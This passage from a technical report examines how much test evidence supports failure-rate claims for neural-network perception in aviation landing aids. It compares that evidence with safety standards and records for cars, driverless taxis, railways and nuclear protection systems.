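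Daedalean used these validation images in place of a final test set, which it had not collected because the system was still in development. It also left out one runway with strongly biased errors when calculating its statistical guarantees. The guarantees assume a hypothetical test set of a million images with the same average errors. Producing that set would take about six weeks' work by 20 people and 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, which is only about 1,850 approaches of 90 seconds each.

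Successive errors were also correlated for about three seconds, or 18 images. Pai's formula for the braking aid assumes that twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds are independent. Daedalean measured geometric errors, not missed detections, but the result suggests that this assumption could be badly wrong. Balduzzi and colleagues also assume independence when they calculate how often the system would lose a runway. If the network misses the runway in 10% of images and the system gives up after ten misses in a row, they put the probability of a loss at 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ in five minutes. Their calculation leaves out the slow computer, which caused the losses in Florida.

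Daedalean concluded that the system performed well and that the causes of its failures were well understood. The FAA published the report with a notice that it is not FAA policy and does not necessarily represent the agency's views. The project was meant to inform future policy and did not include approval of the system for use.

### Airbus's trials and the airport-sign reader

Airbus fitted an airliner with cameras, other sensors and computers for its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project. Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* explains that the aim was to land almost anywhere without relying on navigation equipment at the airport. Ducoffe and colleagues, some of whom work for Airbus, cite the project as a demonstration that deep learning can find runways. A successful demonstration shows that the function can work, but readers can estimate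 a failure rate only if the developer also reports how many approaches the aircraft flew and how many failed.

Christensen and colleagues cite the airport-sign classifier as showing that learned components can be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C. But its two networks learned from simulated images, the data requirements named only three airports, and the developers did not measure how often both networks are wrong at the same time. The classifier work therefore does not establish a failure rate for real signs.

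### Counting approaches instead of images

The table below shows the lowest failure rate that each body of evidence could support with 95% confidence if the system had made no errors. Each airport in an image set counts as one case, because its images show the same surroundings and markings. Each real flight or approach also counts as one case.

| Evidence | Independent cases | Failure rate supported by a perfect result |
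|---|---|---|
| Xwing's runway detector (3,488 images) | 9 flights | 28% |
| Daedalean's Florida flights | 18 approaches | 15% |
| LARD, 103 real images | 36 airports | 8% |
| LARD, 2,221 synthetic images | 40 airports | 7% |
| LARD 2.0, test half | About 130 airports, all synthetic | 2.3% |
| Daedalean's hypothetical million images | About 1,850 approaches | 0.16% |

Two of the 18 Florida approaches failed, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 15% to 31%. Even 31% is optimistic, because the approaches took place on one day at two airports.

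None of these reaches the 3,000 failure-free approaches needed to support a rate of 10⁻³, the airliner limit for a minor failure condition. Balduzzi and colleagues grade wrong guidance on a pilot's display as major, and supporting the airliner limit of 10⁻⁵ for that condition would take 300,000 failure-free approaches. They grade the same error as catastrophic in a fully autonomous landing, which would raise the number to three billion. Their system is for small private aircraft, which come under different rules, but 18 approaches would be far too few for any limit of this kind.

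Even if an independent cross-check means the camera may give one false position in 10,000 approaches, the test still needs 30,000 approaches, about 16 times as many as the million images would cover. Trials on that scale are possible. A panellist quoted by Autonomy Global says that Iris Automation, a drone-safety company, flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train its detection software. A similar number of new encounters without a miss would support a miss rate of about one in 5,700.

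### Approvals and demonstrations

PilotEye, which uses cameras to detect other aircraft, is the perception product with the best-documented certification application. Avidyne, an American avionics company, supplies the hardware, and Daedalean supplies the neural networks. Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness* reports that Avidyne applied in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft design. The intended level was C, and EASA was to review the application alongside the FAA.

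Reports on PilotEye mostly give detection ranges. Aerospace Testing International reports that it can detect a small Cessna at two miles. Warwick's *Leonardo Flight Tests Daedalean's AI-Based Visual Awareness System* reports that Daedalean's system detected traffic at up to 2.5 nautical miles in helicopter trials and was "on track" to become the first certified cockpit application of machine learning. A maximum range does not indicate how often the system misses an aircraft at that distance. These accounts describe an application for certification and an intention to obtain it, but not whether the authorities later granted approval.

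| System | Function | Documented status | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins Aerospace's altitude network | Suggests a cruising altitude, without perception | The FAA agreed on a means of compliance | D |
| PilotEye | Detects other aircraft | Avidyne applied for approval in 2021 | C intended |
| Daedalean's landing guidance | Locates the aircraft relative to a runway | Flight demonstrations | C proposed for a pilot's display |
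| Joby Aviation's taxi system | Stops for obstacles on the ground | Demonstration | Not stated |
| Airport-sign classifier | Reads signs | Research case for certification | C |
| GE Aerospace's runway alignment | Keeps the aircraft on the centreline after touchdown | Hypothetical design | A assumed |

The network in this table with the clearest regulatory progress does not read images. Collins chose its modest function to test the certification process, and worked with the FAA on it for more than a year. Paul and colleagues assigned their runway-alignment system level A, the most stringent level, for research purposes only, and they warn that existing standards may not be adequate for it.

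Demonstrations have become more ambitious. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) reports that Daedalean and Moog, an aerospace manufacturer, flew a Bell OH-58 helicopter that navigated without GPS by recognising features on the ground. The flights also tested traffic detection and landing guidance. An experimental aircraft can fly such a system under its crew's supervision, but approval for general use requires evidence covering all the pilots, airports and weather within the permitted conditions.

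## How cars, railways and nuclear plants handle the same problem

Published trials of landing cameras cover tens of approaches, whereas driverless taxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles and nuclear engineers can test a shutdown system on tens of thousands of simulated emergencies. Whether this evidence is enough depends on the safety target, which each industry sets differently. Many of these industries' standards derive from IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission wrote for electronic safety systems in any industry.

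### IEC 61508 and its integrity levels

IEC 61508 deals with safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers estimate the risk without the function, decide how far the function must reduce it, and assign a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The SIL limits the probability of failure on demand if the function has to act no more than once a year, or the rate of dangerous failures per hour if it acts more often or runs continuously.

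Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, sets out how much failure-free experience would support each limit with 95% confidence.

| Level | Failures per demand, below | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
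| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

At each level the two limits differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year. A function that fails on one demand in 10,000, with one demand a year, fails about once in 10,000 years, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. The risk is about the same in both columns, but testing the per-demand limit takes 30,000 demands, which testers can simulate one after another, while testing the hourly limit takes 300 million hours, or 34,000 years.

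IEC 61508 relies on process for software, much as DO-178C does. Ladkin notes that the standard sets no numerical requirement for software, because its limits apply to random failures and it classes software failures as systematic. Developers instead follow lists of recommended techniques, which become more demanding at higher safety integrity levels.

The standard includes an annex on judging existing software by its operating history, but Ladkin considers it too thin for non-experts to apply. The method requires future inputs to have the same distribution as the recorded ones, and the record to include every failure. In one assessment, the developer assured the assessors that the software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when they switched on a GPS jammer. A complete record is also hard to obtain for perception, because nobody may notice that a car's camera missed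 a pedestrian who then stepped back onto the pavement.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still in force, mentions AI only as a way of correcting faults and advises against it from SIL 2 upwards. Voting on a third edition of the standard's first part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The draft includes AI in its scope as a class of software technology, but refers developers to other documents for guidance. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

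One of those other documents may be ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI inside safety functions and on conventional functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. A fuller series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to guide developers who build AI into safety functions, according to BSI, the British standards body. Its part with worked examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

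### Cars that work as designed and still misjudge the road

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and covers harm from malfunctioning electronics. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe the injury could be (S1 to S3), how often the car is in the relevant situation (E1 to E4), and how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid harm (C1 to C3). The sum of the three numbers gives the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A total of 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D, the most demanding. Hazards with lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

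Suppose an emergency braking system brakes hard for no reason. On a busy motorway this could rate S3, E4 and C3, which makes it ASIL D. At walking pace in a car park it might rate S1, E4 and C1, which needs no ASIL. Removing the driver raises the rating of many hazards, because no one in the car can correct a mistake.

For ASIL D, random hardware faults must cause the hazard less than once in 10⁸ hours. Software has no such limit and relies on reviews, coverage measurements and similar work. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on workshops where Swedish automotive experts confirmed that these methods largely conflict with the nature of neural networks. It recommends borrowing knowledge from aerospace, although aerospace has the same difficulty.

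A more basic problem is that a perception error may involve no malfunction. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. Nothing in the car had broken, and its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was not watching the road.

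ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses harm caused by functional insufficiencies, which are limits in what the designers specified or in how well the system performs. An insufficiency becomes dangerous when a triggering condition occurs, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle.

This suits perception better than the word "failure" does. A broken camera has failed because it no longer works as it did when new, and replacing it cures the problem. A network that misses a pedestrian in low sun is working exactly as it did in the laboratory, and an identical replacement would miss the same pedestrian. The useful questions are which conditions cause the error, how often they occur, and what happens next. As a rough calculation,

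rate of harm = rate of triggering condition × P(error in that condition) × P(nobody prevents the harm)

If a car meets a pedestrian against low sun once in 1,000 hours, the camera misses one in 100 of those pedestrians, and the driver fails to brake for one in 100 of those the camera misses, then the car fails to brake for a pedestrian at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. With no driver and no other sensor to help, the rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour.

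Developers can do this calculation only for conditions they have thought of, so ISO 21448 also requires them to look for unknown hazardous situations, for example by driving in varied conditions, and to keep watching for them once the vehicle is in service. Developers must set and justify their own acceptance criterion. Aviation has no separate category for the hazards this standard covers, although the 737 MAX's MCAS function would fit it well.

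ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards' ideas to AI in road vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, justify its data, and argue that the remaining errors do not create an unreasonable risk. This process resembles aviation's learning assurance but has no level C ceiling.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the whole self-driving vehicle. It requires a safety case, which is an assurance case for the vehicle's safety, and an independent assessment of that case. It lists topics the developer must address but doesn't prescribe methods or a maximum crash rate. The developer must also measure whether the safety case's assumptions hold once the vehicle is in service. A learned component fits into this scheme more easily than into DO-178C because no one has to trace its weights to requirements. The drawback is that the scheme relies heavily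 on the assessor to spot a weak argument.

### How many driverless miles are enough

American car manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator intervenes mainly through investigations and recalls. Companies may need state permits to run driverless taxis, but they do not need the kind of design approval an airliner must have before it carries passengers. They can therefore collect evidence on public roads that an aircraft manufacturer cannot collect in passenger service.

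American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. An often-cited RAND Corporation study calculated that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. The calculation uses the usual rule for failure-free testing and excludes everything the developer knew about the car before the test.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, add that knowledge using a cautious form of Bayesian statistics. Most Bayesian methods require a degree of belief for every possible fatality rate (a complete prior distribution), which few assessors could justify. Their method requires only a probability θ that the car has met an engineering goal ε, here a fatality rate 100 times lower than human drivers'. Many prior distributions are consistent with that probability,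 and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

When there are no fatalities, the worst case is a car that either just meets the goal or is just worse than the limit p. For 95% confidence, the miles needed are

n = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

| Belief before road testing that the car meets the goal | Fatality-free miles needed to match human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
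| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the prior belief, because an assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no further evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the belief could come from a simple, conventionally verified safety system that backs up the learned software. Even so, 90% confidence in a goal 100 times better than human driving would itself require strong evidence.

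If a single fatality occurs, the same theorem requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million, given a 90% prior belief that the car meets the goal. In the worst case, any car that meets the goal would now be almost perfect, with one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles, so a fatality strongly suggests that this car does not meet it.

Software updates and new cities also weaken the evidence. Suppose one version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is 99% confident that the next version is no worse, that version needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, more than the first version needed, because the assessor no longer has a direct belief that the new version meets the goal.

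### What the newest crash rates show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police records for human drivers in the same areas. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and included only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates.

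| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | Teoh and colleagues |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | Waymo |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | Waymo |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | Waymo |

Companies must report even small crashes, while people leave about 32% of injury crashes unreported. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate in its comparison to account for the missing reports. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

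Waymo also leaves out motorways and weights the crash figures for human drivers towards the districts where its cars drive most, since crowded streets have more crashes. Such choices may help explain why results for the same city can differ so much. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, but these include many without injuries. It also reports 4% more police-reportable crashes in Austin, where the sample was small.

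The human baseline includes drunk and tired drivers and old cars, so beating it does not show that Waymo's cars drive better than a careful person in a new car. Vehicle age seems to matter little, because in a 25-million-mile insurance study cited by Waymo, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models. Nobody has equally good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers. The comparison also does not adjust for time of day, and none of the cities has much snow.

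The figures for the worst crashes come from very few events. Waymo had about three crashes with serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The difference is far too large to be chance, but Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot obtain the police report in time. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance at the 2013 national rate.

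These rates all pool many software versions and describe whole vehicles. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and their software can slow the car when its confidence is low. The low crash rate is strong evidence that learned perception can be part of a safe vehicle, but nobody can calculate a camera network's error rate from it. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and uses crash data only to check the result afterwards. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate rates for them.

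### Why this works for crashes and not for 10⁻⁹

The method works because ordinary driving causes harm often enough to measure. The table below shows the event-free distance needed to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that a vehicle matches each rate, assuming an average speed of 20 miles an hour.

| Event | Rate per hour | Event-free miles needed | Share of Waymo's 271.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
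| Human driver in an injury crash | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.8 million | 0.3% |
| Human driver in a crash with serious injury or death | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 14 million | 5% |
| Road fatality, at the 2013 national rate | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 275 million | 101% |
| Catastrophic failure condition at the airliner limit | 10⁻⁹ | 60 billion | 22,000% |

Waymo's record is therefore ample for estimating injury rates, marginal for death rates, and about 220 times too small for aviation's strictest limit. A fleet's record can include crashes and still be useful. Waymo's injury rate is precise because its fleet has had about 180 injury crashes. An airliner manufacturer cannot refine its estimate by waiting for catastrophes to count, because each one might kill hundreds of people.

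### Railways and the problem of stopping in time

European railway software followed EN 50128 for signalling and EN 50657 for trains until EN 50716 replaced both in 2023. These standards use integrity levels like those of IEC 61508 and rely on the development process to assure software. Railways also accept service history as evidence in some cases, and Zhao and colleagues cite the signalling standard EN 50129 as an example. Littlewood mentions a target of 10⁻¹² failures per hour for some railway applications, a thousand times stricter than aviation's limit.

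Railways have mostly avoided the perception problem. Signalling keeps trains apart without anyone having to see them, and many driverless metros keep people off the track with fences and platform doors. An ordinary main line is too open for that, so a driverless train there would have to detect people and fallen trees itself from a long way off. At 100 kilometres an hour, a train braking at 0.8 m/s² needs about 480 metres to stop. At that distance, a person half a metre across would be less than four pixels wide in a 4,000-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60-degree view.

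The German research project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, began in 2022 and has worked on a safety argument for learned obstacle detection on driverless regional trains. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes a railway method for deriving the success rate such a detector needs from the number of people expected on the track. If a train meets a person on the track once in 10,000 hours, and the risk analysis allows one missed person in a million hours, the detector may miss one person in 100. Supporting that figure takes 300 encounters without a miss, or about three million hours of ordinary service. A fleet of 100 trains running 12 hours a day would need nearly seven years to accumulate those hours.

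Staged tests with dummies on the track would be much quicker, but they may not resemble real encounters. Railways could also compare the detector with human drivers, who often see an obstacle too late to stop. That would be a lower target, closer to the one used for driverless taxis.

### Nuclear plants and modest claims

A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when readings such as temperature or pressure pass a limit. The system rarely has to act, so engineers state its reliability per demand, meaning for each time it is needed. Ladkin adds that some of these systems return to the same starting state after each use, which makes it reasonable to treat demands as independent trials. This reasoning does not apply to successive images from a moving camera, because the camera does not return to the same starting state between images.

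The primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, runs on about 100,000 lines of software and was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood reports that the experts had evidence about the development process, extensive tests and one of the largest code analyses ever attempted, but agreed that this evidence supported a claim of only one failure in 1,000 demands. Parts of the code could not be analysed, and the tests were not statistically representative of real demands. The engineers re-examined the safety of the whole plant and found that the weaker figure was enough. Testers later ran a statistical test large enough to support the original figure, which requires about 46,000 failure-free demands for 99% confidence.

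The plant could accept the weaker figure partly because it also has a much simpler, hard-wired backup. Littlewood shows how such a backup can strengthen the argument without the unsafe assumption that two systems fail independently. The backup may be simple enough for engineers to estimate its probability of perfection. If it is imperfect, the calculation assumes that it fails whenever the primary system fails:

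P(both fail) = P(primary fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

This requires only that the primary system's failures are independent of whether the backup has a fault, which is easier to defend than independence between the two systems' failures. If the primary system fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the combined failure probability is 10⁻⁵ per demand, or about 10⁻⁹ per hour at one demand a year. Nuclear engineers can therefore reach aviation's number from two modest claims, provided that demands are rare and the backup is simple.

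A landing camera must give a correct position throughout every approach, and no simple circuit can find a runway. An emergency braking camera is seldom needed, so its missed obstacles are measured per demand, meaning each time the car needs to brake. But it can also brake needlessly at any moment, so its false alarms are measured per hour.

The nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States published joint principles on AI in September 2024. The regulators advise developers to start with existing nuclear standards and to base their precautions on the consequences of a failure and how independently the AI acts. A protection system that compares readings with fixed limits has little need for a neural network, so there is less pressure to approve one than in transport.

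### The fields compared

| Field | Target | Unit | Evidence accepted | Present use of learned perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure condition | Flight hour | Analysis of the system, with development assurance for software | Research, demonstrations and applications for approval |
| Cars with a driver | 10⁻⁸ for hardware faults at ASIL D; the developer's own criterion for perception | Hour | Hardware analysis, development process, tests of triggering conditions | Common in driver assistance |
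| Driverless taxis | No fixed number; human crash rates serve as the comparison | Million miles | Safety case before release, crash statistics afterwards | Public service in several American cities |
| Railways | 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4 | Hour | Development process, safety case, sometimes service history | Research and trials |
| Nuclear plants | 10⁻³ for Sizewell B's protection software | Demand | Development process, code analysis, simulated demands, a diverse backup | Mainly inspection aids, outside reactor protection |
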